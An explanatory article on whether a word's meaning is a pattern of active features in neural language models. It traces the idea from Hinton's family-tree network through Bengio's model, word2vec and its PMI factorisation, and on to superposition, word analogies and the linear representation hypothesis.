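# Word meaning as a set of active features in neural language models

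## What does it mean to call a word's meaning a set of active features?

One theory holds that a word gets its meaning from many features being active together. For "cat", these might include furry, pet and predator, plus many others that have no handy name. Psychologists had versions of this idea in the 1930s, long before anyone could test it on a machine. It matters again because of language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. A language model turns every word it reads into a long list of numbers, and interpretability researchers, who study what happens inside these programs, search those numbers for features of roughly this kind.

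The idea's best-known advocate is Geoffrey Hinton, a computer scientist who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics. In the abstract of his June 2025 *Richard Gregory Memorial Lecture* for the University of Bristol, Hinton describes a theory in which a word's meaning is "just a pattern of activation of a large set of features". He adds that such a pattern is easy to build into a neural network, a web of small computing units (or neurons) joined by connections of adjustable strength. Each feature has its own unit, which switches on when the feature applies to the word.

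### Two theories of meaning

In *Geoffrey Hinton on Artificial Intelligence*, an interview with Yascha Mounk later that year, Hinton listed the features of "cat" as animate, hairy, about the size of a breadbox, and domestic or at least possibly domestic. "Dog" is another big set of features that overlaps a lot with the set for "cat", which is why cats and dogs seem alike. *Why the godfather of AI says skeptics are underestimating AI’s abilities* (Buntz, 2024) reports an earlier talk in which Hinton used the example of "lion" and "tiger", both large, carnivorous and feline.

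The feature theory explains similarity best. Hinton told Mounk that if most men in his culture had to choose between two absurd claims, that all dogs are male and all cats female or the reverse, they would instantly find the first less absurd, without any reasoning. He explained that, for these men, the features of "cat" overlap more with those of "woman" than with those of "man". This is an anecdote, not an experiment, but it illustrates how a set of features differs from a dictionary definition. Cats are not mostly female, but if Hinton is right, the meaning of "cat" for these men still includes an association with women, along with features such as fur.

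Hinton calls the rival view the structuralist theory. It holds that a word's meaning is "how it relates to other words in your head", as Buntz quotes him. In this theory, people hold many propositions, such as "cats chase mice" and "a kitten is a young cat", and the roles "cat" plays in them determine what it means. These relations can naturally be drawn as a graph, with words as points and labelled lines showing how they are related.

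The structuralist theory explains reasoning well. *Learning to predict the next word*, a set of course slides by Hinton, Srivastava and Swersky, gives the rule that if x has mother y and y has husband z, then x has father z. Anyone with a graph of these relationships can follow the lines to the answer, but it is much less obvious how to get it from a list of x's features. The feature "predator" has a smaller version of this problem, since it indicates that cats hunt but not that they hunt mice. Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of artificial intelligence, used the limitations of perceptrons (an early and very simple neural network) to argue for graphs over lists of features.

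According to the slides, both sides are wrong to treat the two theories as rivals, because a neural network can use features to represent the relations in the graph. The network converts each word into active features, and interactions between the features of the words so far predict the features of the next word. Hinton showed this in the mid-1980s with a tiny network that learned facts about two family trees. The network represents each word by its features, which are shaped during training by the word's relations to other words. So when Hinton says in an interview that the meaning of "cat" is a bunch of active features, he leaves out the learned interactions between features, which are half of his own view and without which the features would do very little.

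### Counting features

A small table makes the claims about similarity easier to check.

| | furry | pet | predator | large | has wheels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| cat | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| dog | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| tiger | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| car | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

*Illustrative only: an invented table with hand-picked features, not the output of any model. 1 means active, 0 means inactive.*

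Cat and dog share two active features, cat and tiger share two, and cat and car share none. But tiger and car share one (both are large), and so do tiger and dog (both are furry), which would make a tiger as similar to a car as to a dog. The problem is the choice of features. Adding animate, has legs and eats meat makes the animals more similar to one another than to the car. Similarity measured this way depends on which features are listed, and a theorist who picks them by hand can get almost any answer. That is why the word "large" in Hinton's "large set of features" matters, and why it matters even more that a network can learn its features without a theorist to choose them.

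The table also shows how new knowledge spreads. Suppose the network has another unit, for "sleeps on the sofa", with a connection from each of the five feature units, all starting at zero. The network then learns that cats sleep on sofas. A simple learning rule divides a total weight of 1 evenly among the features active for "cat", so the connections from furry, pet and predator each get a weight of one third. "Cat" now scores 1 on the sofa unit. "Dog" and "tiger" each score two thirds because they share two of those features with "cat", although this training involved only cats.

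Next the network learns that tigers do not sleep on sofas. It trains on the two facts in turn, dividing each correction equally among the connections from the active features, until it gets both right. The connections settle at 0.2 for furry, 0.6 for pet, 0.2 for predator and −0.4 for large. The output for "dog" rises to 0.8, because learning about tigers shifted weight from the features cats share with tigers to "pet", which cats share with dogs but not tigers.

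People seem to extend what they learn about one thing to similar things. Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart give an example in *Distributed Representations*, a founding text of this approach from the 1980s. Someone who learns that chimpanzees like onions will probably think it a bit more likely that gorillas do. If they then learn that gibbons and orangutans dislike onions, they will lower their estimate for gorillas, because the liking now looks peculiar to chimpanzees. A network generalizes this way automatically, provided that all the apes share one part of their pattern and differ in the rest.

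Shared features make it considerably easier for a program to predict text. Hinton, Srivastava and Swersky compare two sentences, one about a cat that got squashed in the garden on Friday and one about a dog that got flattened in the yard on Monday. Having seen the first should help with predicting the second. It doesn't help a program that only counts how often particular runs of three words occur, because that program treats "cat" and "dog" as different symbols. If cat and dog, garden and yard, and Friday and Monday each share most of their features, what a program learns from the first sentence automatically applies to the second.

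### One unit per concept, or many

In a distributed representation, each item is a pattern over many units, and each unit helps represent many items. The alternative is to give "cat" a single unit that represents only cats, which Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart call a local representation.

A local code is easy to understand because the layout of the network mirrors the layout of the knowledge, and it makes names easy to attach. But training the cat unit leaves the dog unit unchanged, so the designer has to add another mechanism for generalisation. Each new concept also needs a spare unit with suitable connections. Hinton and his co-authors calculate that in a network of a million units, each connected at random to ten thousand others, the chance that any unit connects to all six units in a given set is one in a million. A distributed code needs no spare unit, because it represents a new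 concept as a new pattern over the existing units.

The distinction between local and distributed codes is not sharp. One common remedy for the local code lets activity spread from the cat unit to the units for similar concepts, so thinking of a cat activates many units under either scheme. The cat table also combines the two codes. Its code for words is distributed because each word is a pattern over five columns, but its code for features is local because each feature has its own column. Hinton's "one neuron per feature" combines them in the same way.

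In *Distributed Representations*, the interpretability researcher Chris Olah (2023) argues that the term "distributed representation" covers two different arrangements. Four colours and four shapes make sixteen coloured shapes, and a local code needs sixteen units to represent them, one for each combination. A code with one unit for each colour and one for each shape needs only eight, and a red square activates two of them. Olah calls this composition. Four units are enough if each coloured shape gets an arbitrary on-off pattern, which Olah calls superposition. But this loses the advantage of the cat table, because the patterns for a red square and a red circle need not have anything in common. Olah thinks that the generalisation composition allows competes with the saving in units from superposition, although a network can mix the two arrangements when only a few features are active at a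 time. A feature theory of meaning needs at least some composition.

"Set" is a loose word for all this. An element is either in a set or out of it, while a unit can be active to any degree, and so can a feature. Suppose that, on the five columns in order, cat is (0.9, 0.9, 0.6, 0.1, 0), dog is (0.8, 1.0, 0.3, 0.4, 0) and tiger is (0.9, 0, 1.0, 0.9, 0). These numbers are as invented as the others. In place of counting shared features, multiply the two values in each column and add up the results:

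similarity(a, b) = a₁b₁ + a₂b₂ + … + a₅b₅

Cat and dog now score 1.84 and cat and tiger score 1.50, so the two pairs are no longer tied. If every activation is either one or zero, the same formula counts the shared features. "Pattern of activation" is therefore more accurate than "set of active features", which is shorthand for it.

### The words for what is inside a language model

In a real model, nobody has labelled the columns. *Building meaning dog or ostrich*, an explainer from the mathematics magazine Plus, gives a list of numbers for "cat" that begins −0.241414, 0.287426, 0.165113, −0.431581. Nobody can tell by looking whether any of these represents furriness. The rest of the terminology is needed to describe where such numbers are found in a model.

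A language model, in the technical sense that Jurafsky and Martin (2026) give in *Speech and Language Processing*, computes how probable each possible next word is, given the words so far. Strictly it works with *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. Common English words mostly come out as one token each. Other languages fare worse: in Jurafsky and Martin's example, a German title of twelve words by Einstein breaks into 27 tokens. For each token in its vocabulary the model stores a *vector*, which is just a list of numbers, and which one can also picture as a point in a space with as many dimensions as the list has entries. This stored vector is the *word embedding*. It is the same for "cat" in every sentence. (Many writers, Jurafsky and Martin among them, also use "embedding" for vectors that already reflect the context.)

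When a model processes "the cat sat on the", it looks up the word embedding of each token and passes the vectors through a series of *layers*, or stages of computation. Nearly all current language models are transformers, in which each layer has two parts. Attention brings in information from other tokens, and the feed-forward network works on each token separately. Each part adds its output to the token's vector instead of overwriting it, and the running total is called the *residual stream*. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) developed this picture of the transformer. At the position of "cat", the stream starts as the word embedding, and every layer adds to it before the model makes its prediction.

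*Activations* are all the numbers the model computes for a particular text, including the residual stream. They differ from the model's weights, which are connection strengths learned in training that stay fixed as it processes text. So "the active features of cat" could refer to features in the stored word embedding or in the activations at "cat" in one sentence, and the two may differ a good deal.

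A *property* is something people say of a thing, such as that a cat has whiskers, is furry or hunts mice. A *feature* is part of a model. In the earliest networks it was a single unit, and in current ones it is usually a direction in the activations, meaning a fixed weighted sum of the activation values that rises and falls with something describable in the text. The column headings in the cat table are properties, and it is a hypothesis that a model has a matching feature for each. It might have one for furry but not for pet.

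### Presence, use and meaning

In the talk that Buntz reported, Hinton said that language models turn words into features, let the features interact, and predict the features of the next word. He said of this process, "that is understanding". He was making at least three claims, and evidence for one is not necessarily evidence for the others.

Researchers can train a probe, a simple classifier that reads a network's activations, to test whether the activations contain information about a property. Finding that information is weaker evidence than finding a feature for the property. In Olah's example of coloured shapes, the local code has one unit for each combination of colour and shape, so a probe can detect red by adding up the units for red circle, red square and the other red shapes. Yet Olah would not say that this network has a "red" feature, because nothing in the network is shared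 by all red things.

A direction in the activations might track furriness accurately without affecting anything the model writes. To find out whether the model uses the feature, researchers have to strengthen or remove it and see whether the output changes as expected from a change in furriness.

It is unclear whether the features amount to meaning. Suppose a spreadsheet holds the cat table, and a short program answers "is a cat furry?" by looking up the cell. The answers depend on the features, but hardly anyone would conclude that the spreadsheet understands "cat". It may only lack what Hinton's account would add, a far larger stock of features that are learned and that interact. Or features may be the wrong kind of thing to be meanings, as some philosophers hold, because the meanings of most words cannot be broken down into components.

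## How can features of meaning be learned from text alone?

A person chose the columns of the cat table, but a language model gets only text, so any features it has for "cat" must come from the way people use the word. Hinton's 1986 family-tree network showed how this can happen, and it is small enough to follow from input to output. Current language models learn their word embeddings in much the same way.

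### Two families and 104 facts

*Learning Distributed Representations of Concepts* (Hinton, 1986) uses two family trees, one English and one Italian, with twelve people in each. The trees have the same shape, so every English person has an Italian counterpart. Twelve relations link the people: father, mother, husband, wife, son, daughter, uncle, aunt, brother, sister, nephew and niece. Each fact matches a person and a relation with everyone who fits, so "Colin's aunts are Margaret and Jennifer" is one fact. The two trees contain 104 facts.

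The network receives a person and a relation and must output the people who fit. It has 24 input units for people and 12 for relations, so a question about Colin's aunts switches on the Colin unit and the aunt unit. In this local code, Colin's input is no more like his sister Charlotte's than like an Italian grandmother's. Hinton chose it to remove any clue about which features might be useful. He noted that words are much the same, because their form reveals very little about their meaning. For example, "cat" looks more like "car" than like "dog".

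The 24 person units feed a bottleneck of six hidden units, and the 12 relation units feed another six. Both groups of six feed a central layer of 12 units, which feeds a further six, and these drive 24 output units, one per person. Any information about Colin that the network uses to answer a question about him has to pass through the activations of the first six hidden units. Only one person unit is on at a time, so those activations differ between Colin and anyone else only because of the weights on the six connections from each person's unit. Colin's six weights play the same role for him as a word embedding does for a token.

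The weights start out small and random, and the first answers are worthless. The training program compares each output with the right answer and adds up the squared errors. It then works backwards through the layers, using the chain rule of calculus to find how much the total error E would change if each weight w changed slightly. This procedure is backpropagation, which is still the standard way to train neural networks. Every weight then takes a small step in the direction that lowers the error:

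Δw = −ε · ∂E/∂w

Here ε sets the size of the step. Hinton's actual rule also carried over part of the previous step to speed up learning. He trained the network on 100 of the facts for 1,500 sweeps and kept the other four for a test. After every update he shrank all the weights by 0.2%, so a connection stayed strong only if it kept reducing the error. Without this shrinking, the network needed just 573 sweeps to bring the error close to zero, but the shrinking made the weights easier to interpret.

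### What the hidden units came to encode

Hinton then looked at the weights from the 24 people to their six hidden units and found features that none of the facts mentions. Unit 1 mostly separated the English from the Italians, while most of the other units did not encode nationality. Unit 2 encoded generation, with intermediate activity for the middle generation. Unit 6 encoded which branch of the family a person belonged to.

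The question "Who is Arthur's father?" shows why these features are useful. The relation "father" implies that the answer is male and one generation up. If Arthur's six numbers indicate that he is English, in the middle generation and from a particular branch of the family, the answer has to be an English man of the oldest generation from that branch, which leaves only Christopher. Hinton uses the term "micro-inference" for each step in which features of the person and the relation together imply a feature of the answer.

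The weights that implement "one generation up" also help with questions about mothers, uncles and aunts, for anyone in either family. A change to those weights that reduces the error on one fact tends to reduce it on many others, so training keeps changing them in the same direction. Training strengthens a weight much less if it helps with only one fact, and weight decay shrinks it toward zero. With only six units to describe 24 people, the network can get the answers right most easily by using features that many facts share, such as generation, even though the training rule doesn't specifically reward them.

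None of the six person units encoded sex, which at first surprised Hinton. He thought the choice of relations was probably the reason. All twelve relations determine the sex of the answer, as "aunt" does, so the sex of the person in the question adds no information. One of the six relation units served only to predict whether the answer was male or female. Hinton expected that a relation such as "spouse" would have put more pressure on the person units to encode sex too.

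A network therefore learns the features its task requires, which may not be the ones people find obvious. A network that learns from text will encode that cats are furry to the extent that furriness helps it predict words.

Hinton ran the whole procedure twice, from different random weights, and tested each network on four new facts. One network got all four right and the other got three. Seven correct answers out of eight is very little evidence, especially in a toy world with no exceptions to its rules. It is a bit stronger than it sounds, though, because the person in each test question had appeared during training with other answers but never with the correct one. A method that only learned which people go together would have done badly. The network also slightly activated the correct person's counterpart in the other family, as expected if both families shared the same features.

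Hinton wanted to conclude that the network had extracted information hidden in the facts, but he admitted that justifying this would require a general theory of how one should generalise from examples, and he knew of none. He could show only that the results looked sensible in particular cases.

### From family facts to sentences

A word's context can reveal a lot about its meaning, even though ordinary text isn't organized as neat facts about who is related to whom. Hinton and colleagues use the example "She scrommed him with the frying pan", which gives most readers a fair idea of what "scrommed" means. The linguist Zellig Harris made the general point in 1954 that words in similar contexts tend to have similar meanings. Linguists call this the distributional hypothesis.

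In *A Neural Probabilistic Language Model*, Bengio, Ducharme and colleagues (2003) applied Hinton's idea to running text. They started from the problem that a vocabulary of 100,000 words allows 10⁵⁰ sequences of ten words, too many to estimate the probability of each separately from any amount of text. The usual solution at the time was to count short sequences, mostly of three words.

Bengio and his co-authors instead gave each word a list of between 30 and 100 numbers, which they called its feature vector, for a vocabulary of around 17,000 words. To predict the next word, their model looks up the vectors of the last few words and joins them end to end into one long vector x. It then computes

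y = b + Wx + U tanh(d + Hx)

The result y holds one score for every word in the vocabulary, and a final step turns the scores into probabilities that add up to 1. The tanh function maps each number into the range from −1 to 1. W, U and H are tables of weights, and b and d are lists of constants. The model learns all of these together with the feature vectors. After each word of the training text, it adjusts all these values slightly to make the word that came next more probable.

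The formula is smooth, so a small change in a word's vector changes the predictions only slightly. This lets the model apply what it learns from a sentence about a cat to one about a dog. The paper's two examples, "The cat is walking in the bedroom" and "A dog was running in a room", differ at six positions, so choosing one of the two words at each position gives 64 sentences. Training on any one of them makes the other 63 more probable.

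The vectors of "cat" and "dog" become similar because similar words tend to follow them, so training pushes both vectors in similar directions. Hinton's English and Italian counterparts became similar for the same reason. On two collections of text, the model predicted words significantly better than the best counting models at the time.

Bengio and colleagues had also tried counting which words occur near each other, compressing the counts into a few numbers per word, and using these as fixed feature vectors. This didn't work, which looked like evidence that features have to be learned by prediction. Later work suggests otherwise, because the most popular prediction method turned out to be very close to counting.

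### Word2vec

The 2003 model was slow, partly because each prediction requires a score for every word in the vocabulary. Word2vec, released ten years later, removes most of the network. Its best-known version, skip-gram, uses each word in a text to predict the words within a few places of it on either side. *Distributed Representations of Words and Phrases and their Compositionality* (Mikolov, Sutskever and colleagues, 2013) greatly reduced the computation this requires by using negative sampling. With this method, the model learns to distinguish word pairs that came from the text from pairs whose second word was chosen at random, which is easier than predicting the nearby words themselves.

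Every word has two vectors, **w** for when it is the word in the middle and **c** for when it is a neighbour (its context). The formula that measured the similarity of cat and dog gives these two vectors a score, **w**·**c**. The function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) turns this score into a probability that the pair is real. For each pair in the text, training tries to make the following quantity as large as possible:

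log σ(**w** · **c**) + k · E[log σ(−**w** · **c**ₙ)]

The first term grows when the real pair gets a high score. In the second, **c**ₙ is the vector of a randomly drawn word, E is the average over such draws, and k is the number of random words per real one. This term grows when random pairs get low scores.

When "purr" appears near "cat" in the text, training moves the vector of "cat" a little towards the context vector of "purr" and, on average, away from those of k random words. When "purr" appears near "kitten", training also moves the vector of "kitten" towards the context vector of "purr". The vectors of "cat" and "kitten" can therefore end up close together even if the two words never occur in the same sentence.

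Mikolov and his co-authors found that training worked best with 5 to 20 random words per real one on small datasets, while 2 to 5 could be enough on large ones. They also skipped many occurrences of very common words, because almost every noun occurs near "the", so the pair carries little information. On a billion words of news, skipping them cut one training run from 38 minutes to 14 and slightly improved the results. Adding and subtracting the finished vectors could solve some analogies.

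### The table behind the vectors

It was not obvious what word2vec was really computing. Levy and Goldberg (2014), in *Neural Word Embedding as Implicit Matrix Factorization*, worked it out with a short calculation. Take one word and one context, and write x for their score **w**·**c**. Let #(w,c) be the number of times the pair occurs in the text, #(w) and #(c) the number of pairs that contain each of the two, and |D| the total number of pairs. Over the whole text, this pair contributes the following to the objective:

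#(w,c) · log σ(x) + k · (#(w) · #(c) / |D|) · log σ(−x)

The first term pulls x up every time the pair really occurs. The second pulls it down every time the pair comes up by random draw, which happens k · #(w) · #(c) / |D| times on average. The two forces balance where the derivative is zero, and there

x = log( #(w,c) · |D| / (#(w) · #(c)) ) − log k

The first part of this is the *pointwise mutual information* (PMI) of the word and the context. It measures, on a logarithmic scale, how much more often the two occur together than they would by chance. Linguists had used PMI for decades to measure word association.

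For example, suppose a text has 1,000 word pairs. "Cat" is in 100 of them, "purr" is in 20, and both are in 10. If the words were unrelated, they would occur together in 100 × 20 / 1,000 = 2 pairs. They occur together five times as often as that, so their PMI is ln 5 ≈ 1.61. With k = 2, the target for their score is 1.61 − ln 2 ≈ 0.92. This target fits the original yes-or-no question. Training presents the pair as real 10 times and as random about 4 times, so the best estimate of the probability that it is real is 10/14 ≈ 0.71, which matches σ(0.92).

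The targets for all pairs can be arranged in one large table, with a row for each word and a column for each context. Without building this table, word2vec searches for two much smaller ones, one of word vectors and one of context vectors, whose product comes as close to the large table as possible. Levy and Goldberg call this implicit matrix factorisation.

The match can be exact only if the vectors are long enough for every score to vary independently. In practice they are far too short. Levy and Goldberg's experiment on Wikipedia had 189,533 words, so the full table would have about 36 billion cells. Vectors of 500 numbers for all words and contexts contain only about 190 million numbers in total, so most cells can't be exactly right.

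### How compression produces shared features

This lack of space does for word2vec what the six hidden units did for the family trees. A small table of associations shows how.

| | vet | fur | purr | bark | engine | fuel |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| cat | 2 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| dog | 2 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| car | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 |

*Illustrative only: invented association scores. Rows are words, columns are words that occur near them, and 0 means no association.*

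Suppose each word and each context may have only two numbers. The following choice comes as close to the table as any can, measured by total squared error:

- cat (1, 0), dog (1, 0), car (0, 1)
- vet and fur (2, 0), purr and bark (0.5, 0), engine and fuel (0, 2)

For "cat" and "vet" this gives 1 × 2 + 0 × 0 = 2, as in the table. Fourteen of the eighteen cells match exactly. The other four, for "cat" and "dog" with "purr" and "bark", should be 1 or 0 but all come out as 0.5.

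Cat and dog now share a dimension that one might call "animal". There is no such column in the table. The dimension exists because cat and dog have nearly the same associations, and storing the common part once saves space. (Rotating all the vectors together would leave every product unchanged, so the tidy match between "animal" and the first number is a convenience of this example.)

The compressed table has four errors. For example, it somewhat associates dogs with purring, which is wrong. But if the third column had been "sofa" and the text had never mentioned a dog on one, the same 0.5 would have been a sensible guess. Compression fills gaps by analogy, whether a gap reflects the world or too little text. Allowing a third number for each word removes the errors. This number is 1 for cat, −1 for dog, 0.5 for purr, −0.5 for bark and 0 for everything else, so this dimension represents the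 difference between cats and dogs.

Much of what word2vec captures about similarity is already in the counts, before any compression. Levy and Goldberg also represented each word by its entire row of the PMI table, with the same log k subtracted and negative values set to zero. On a standard test of agreement with human similarity ratings, the best version of these long rows reached a correlation of 0.687, against 0.666 for word2vec. Word2vec did much better on grammatical analogies such as "good is to best as smart is to smartest", with 63% correct against 47%. Levy and Goldberg suspected that word2vec did better here because its objective gives more weight to frequent pairs, including those with common words such as "the" and "will".

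### Which features come first

Levy and Goldberg identified the table but not which compressed version of it word2vec learns, and the features depend on that version. Choosing the version with the smallest squared error, as in the toy example, works badly with real PMI values. A pair that never occurs has a PMI of minus infinity, and pairs that hardly ever occur have large negative values, so minimizing the error mostly means fitting these pairs.

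Karkada, Simon and colleagues (2025), in *Closed-Form Training Dynamics Reveal Learned Features and Linear Structure in Word2Vec-like Models*, found a way around this. They replaced word2vec's objective with a simpler formula that nearly equals it while the vectors are short, as they are early in training. *The Spectral Underpinning of word2vec* (2020) had used a similar approximation to explain why the method works at all. With some further simplifications, such as a single vector per word in place of two, Karkada and his co-authors could solve the whole course of training with pen and paper. Their model does find the version with the smallest squared error, but for a different table, whose entry for words i and j is

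M(i,j) = (p(i,j) − p(i)·p(j)) / ½(p(i,j) + p(i)·p(j))

Here p(i,j) is the probability that the two words occur together, and p(i)·p(j) is the probability expected by chance. For "cat" and "purr" in the worked example, these are 0.010 and 0.002, so the entry is 0.008 / 0.006 ≈ 1.33. The values are close to PMI when a pair occurs about as often as expected by chance, but a pair that never occurs has a value of −2, whereas its PMI would be minus infinity.

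The features are the table's eigenvectors, which are independent patterns of association that add up to the whole table. Each has a strength λ, its eigenvalue. If training starts from very small random vectors, the model learns the patterns one after another, strongest first. A pattern stays near its starting size s² for a while, then grows rapidly and levels off. The time this takes is roughly

τ = (1/λ) · ln(λ/s²)

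From a starting size of 0.0001, a pattern of strength 10 takes about 1.2 units of time to learn, and a pattern of strength 1 takes about 9.2. In the toy table, the animal dimension has a strength of 4.1, the vehicle dimension 2.8, and the difference between cat and dog only 1. By the same rule, a model would learn what cats and dogs have in common first and what sets them apart much later. The number of dimensions limits how many of these patterns the model can learn, starting from the strongest.

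The theory fits real training well. Karkada and colleagues trained word2vec and their simplified model on two billion tokens of Wikipedia, with 10,000 words and 200 dimensions. The two learned very similar features in nearly the same order. On a standard set of analogies, word2vec got 68% right and the simplified model 65%. Compressing the new table directly, without gradual training, gave 66%. Compressing the raw PMI table gave 8%, and setting its negative values to zero first raised this to 51%. The match isn't perfect, because word2vec's patterns mix slightly during training. The experiments were also small by current standards.

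The three strongest features correspond to common topics of Wikipedia articles. The words closest to the first are personal names such as "jones", "scott" and "gary", which suggests biography. The second is about government ("council", "national", "republic") and the third about geography ("adjacent", "located", "built"). A military feature ranks around tenth. The words closest to word2vec's hundredth feature include "il", "northern", "worker" and "oak", which have no obvious theme.

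These patterns are quite different from the features Hinton listed for "cat". In this model, the vector for "cat" is a weighted sum of 200 such patterns, and the strongest ones reflect the topics Wikipedia covers, much as the family-tree features reflected the relations Hinton had included. Furriness might well be recoverable from some combination of these patterns, but the theory gives no reason to expect a separate pattern for it.

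Two papers derive more specific shapes from the same kind of table. *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (2026) explains why the vectors for the months lie roughly on a circle. How often two months occur together depends mainly on how far apart they are in the year, counting December as next to January. In *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence*, Nava and Wyart (2026) show that broad categories should separate before narrow ones.

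### Beyond counting pairs

All of this depends on counts of word pairs. Hinton's network learned something that such counts could not have provided, since the answers to its test questions went against the pairwise associations in its training facts. It could do this because it had layers in which features of the person and the relation interact. Word2vec has no such layers, so it can learn that "Arthur" and "Christopher" are associated but cannot work out who Arthur's father is.

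Transformers do have such layers, so how much of the theory carries over to them is an open question, though some of it seems to. *Geometry of Semantics in Next-Token Prediction* (2025) analyses a simplified model that predicts the next token and again finds that concepts emerge as the main patterns in the statistics of the training text. *Vocabulary embeddings organize linguistic structure early in language model training* (2025) reports that in real language models, grammatical and semantic structure appears in the word embeddings early in training, and later training mostly refines the relationships between rare words. *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (2026) suggests why pair counts still matter so much in a transformer. Averaged over a large body of text, the attention from one word to another correlates strongly with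 how often the two occur together.

But pair counts don't explain everything these models learn. *The Mechanistic Emergence of Symbol Grounding in Language Models* (2025) describes an experiment with transcripts of adults talking to children. Each word under study had two separate tokens, one for the thing in the surroundings and one for the spoken word, so the model had to learn from the text that the two go together. The researchers measured how much better the model predicted the spoken word when the token for the matching thing was present. At each stage of training, they also checked how well this improvement could be predicted from the number of times the two tokens had occurred near each other. At first the models relied on these counts, but later they kept improving in ways the counts did not predict. The researchers attribute this later improvement to richer features acquired during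 training.

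## Where in a vector is a feature, and how can there be more features than dimensions?

In the compressed table for "cat", "dog" and "car", the first number of each word stood for "animal". If we rotate all the vectors by 45 degrees, "cat" moves from (1, 0) to (0.71, 0.71), "car" from (0, 1) to (−0.71, 0.71), and the context vector of "vet" from (2, 0) to (1.41, 1.41). "Cat" and "vet" still score 2, because 0.71 × 1.41 + 0.71 × 1.41 ≈ 2, and "car" and "vet" still score 0. But neither number stands for "animal" any more, and the second number is now the same for "cat" and "car".

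Any rotation O, in any number of dimensions, leaves every such score unchanged:

(O**w**) · (O**c**) = **w** · **c**

Word2vec's objective depends on the vectors only through these scores, so every rotated copy of a solution is equally good, and the random starting values determine which one training reaches. Much the same is true of transformers. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) points out that one could apply a random linear transformation to every word embedding, apply its inverse to the weights that read them, and get an identical model with completely different coordinates. So there is usually no reason to expect the seventeenth number in the vector for "cat" to correspond to anything in particular.

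Hinton could still read the individual units of his family-tree network because each unit applied a sigmoid function to its total. A simpler function of this kind, the ReLU, shows why that matters. It leaves positive numbers alone and turns negative ones into zero, so (1, −1) becomes (1, 0). If we first rotate (1, −1) by a quarter turn, we get (1, 1), which the ReLU leaves unchanged, and rotating back gives (1, −1) instead of (1, 0). Rotating the units therefore changes what the network computes, and later weights can't simply undo the change. This makes the individual units special, and a network can benefit from aligning its features with them.

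When Elhage and colleagues trained small networks with a ReLU on each hidden unit, many units represented a single feature if features were often active, but units represented several features each if features were rarely active. Neurons in a transformer's feed-forward networks also apply functions like ReLU, but in large language models, neurons that track one clean feature seem to be rare.

More generally, a feature can be thought of as a direction. Its value in a vector **x** is the dot product **u** · **x**, where **u** is the vector of length 1 that points in that direction. In the rotated example, the "animal" direction is (0.71, 0.71), and the feature's value is 1 for "cat" and 0 for "car". A single coordinate is the special case in which **u** has one 1 and the rest zeros.

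### King, queen and the gender direction

The most famous evidence that features are directions is an analogy. In 2013 Tomas Mikolov and colleagues found that taking the word2vec vector for "king", subtracting "man" and adding "woman" gives a vector close to "queen", so the step from "king" to "queen" is about the same as the step from "man" to "woman". Grindrod (2026) notes in *Sparse Auto-Encoders and Holism about Large Language Models* that the pattern also holds for pairs such as "boy" and "girl" or "uncle" and "aunt". This suggests that the space has a gender direction.

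*Analogies Explained* (2019) gives a reason why the vector for "king", minus "man", plus "woman", should only approximately equal the vector for "queen". The approximation is better the closer "king" and "woman" together come to predicting the same neighbouring words as "man" and "queen" together. Statistical dependence between the two words in each pair adds further error.

The usual test of such analogies makes them look more exact than they are. Linzen (2016), in *Issues in evaluating semantic spaces using word analogies*, ran the standard set of problems on word2vec vectors and let any word count as an answer. In 93% of cases the closest word was the one the sum had started from, which in this example is "king". Most programs exclude the three input words, so the problem doesn't show. When Nissim, van Noord and van der Goot (2019), in *Fair is Better than Sensational*, removed that restriction,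 accuracy on the same problems fell from 74% to 21%, mostly because of answers such as "man is to king as woman is to king". The restriction also distorts claims about prejudice in word embeddings. With "doctor" excluded, "man is to doctor as woman is to" came out as "gynecologist", and with "doctor" allowed the answer was "doctor". (Nissim and her co-authors don't doubt that word embeddings contain human biases. They think analogies are a bad way to measure them.)

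Some of the remaining success depends little on directions. Singular and plural nouns lie close together, so Linzen could solve 70% of the plural problems by picking the nearest neighbour of the third word and ignoring the first two. Taking the step in the wrong direction still solved 45%. If the steps are consistent, reversing the problems should not change accuracy, but accuracy on common capital cities dropped from 90% to 53%.

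Still, the step helps. The full method got 60% right on average across the 14 categories, compared with 24% for the nearest neighbour alone. A gender direction probably exists in these vectors, but it is only part of the difference between "king" and "queen". If the sum is closer to "king" than to "queen", the remaining distance to "queen" is, roughly speaking, longer than the step.

### The linear representation hypothesis

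The linear representation hypothesis is the claim that models represent concepts as directions. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models* (Park, Choe and Veitch, 2023) found that researchers meant at least three things by it. Some meant that pairs such as king and queen differ along a common direction, some that a probe can read a concept from a weighted sum of activations, and some that adding a vector changes one concept in the model's output without changing others. The paper gives definitions that connect all three.

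Their definitions concern the last step of a language model, where it has a vector **λ** for the text so far and a stored output vector **γ**(y) for every token y. The probability that y comes next is proportional to exp(**λ** · **γ**(y)). A concept is anything that can vary by itself, such as male versus female, and word pairs that differ only in that respect exemplify it. The concept has a linear representation among the output vectors if there is one vector **g** such that, for every such pair,

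**γ**(queen) − **γ**(king) = α**g**, with α > 0

The size of α may vary from pair to pair, but the direction may not. The link to probes follows in one line. Dividing the two probabilities and taking the logarithm gives

log( P(queen) / P(king) ) = **λ** · (**γ**(queen) − **γ**(king)) = α(**λ** · **g**)

So reading **λ** along **g** gives the model's own odds of a female over a male word, up to the factor α.

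The second definition concerns texts. For the model, "He is the monarch of England" and "She is the monarch of England" should differ only in gender, so the second should make female words more likely without affecting concepts that can vary independently of gender, such as whether the next word is English or French. Under this definition, the concept has a linear representation if the differences between the **λ** vectors in all such pairs point in the same direction, **h**. Park and colleagues proved that **h** then has a positive product with the concept's **g** and a zero product with the **g** of every independent concept. Adding **h** to **λ** therefore raises the odds of "queen" over "king" without changing the odds of "roi" over "king". The direction for reading a feature, **g**, can thus differ from the direction for writing it, **h**.

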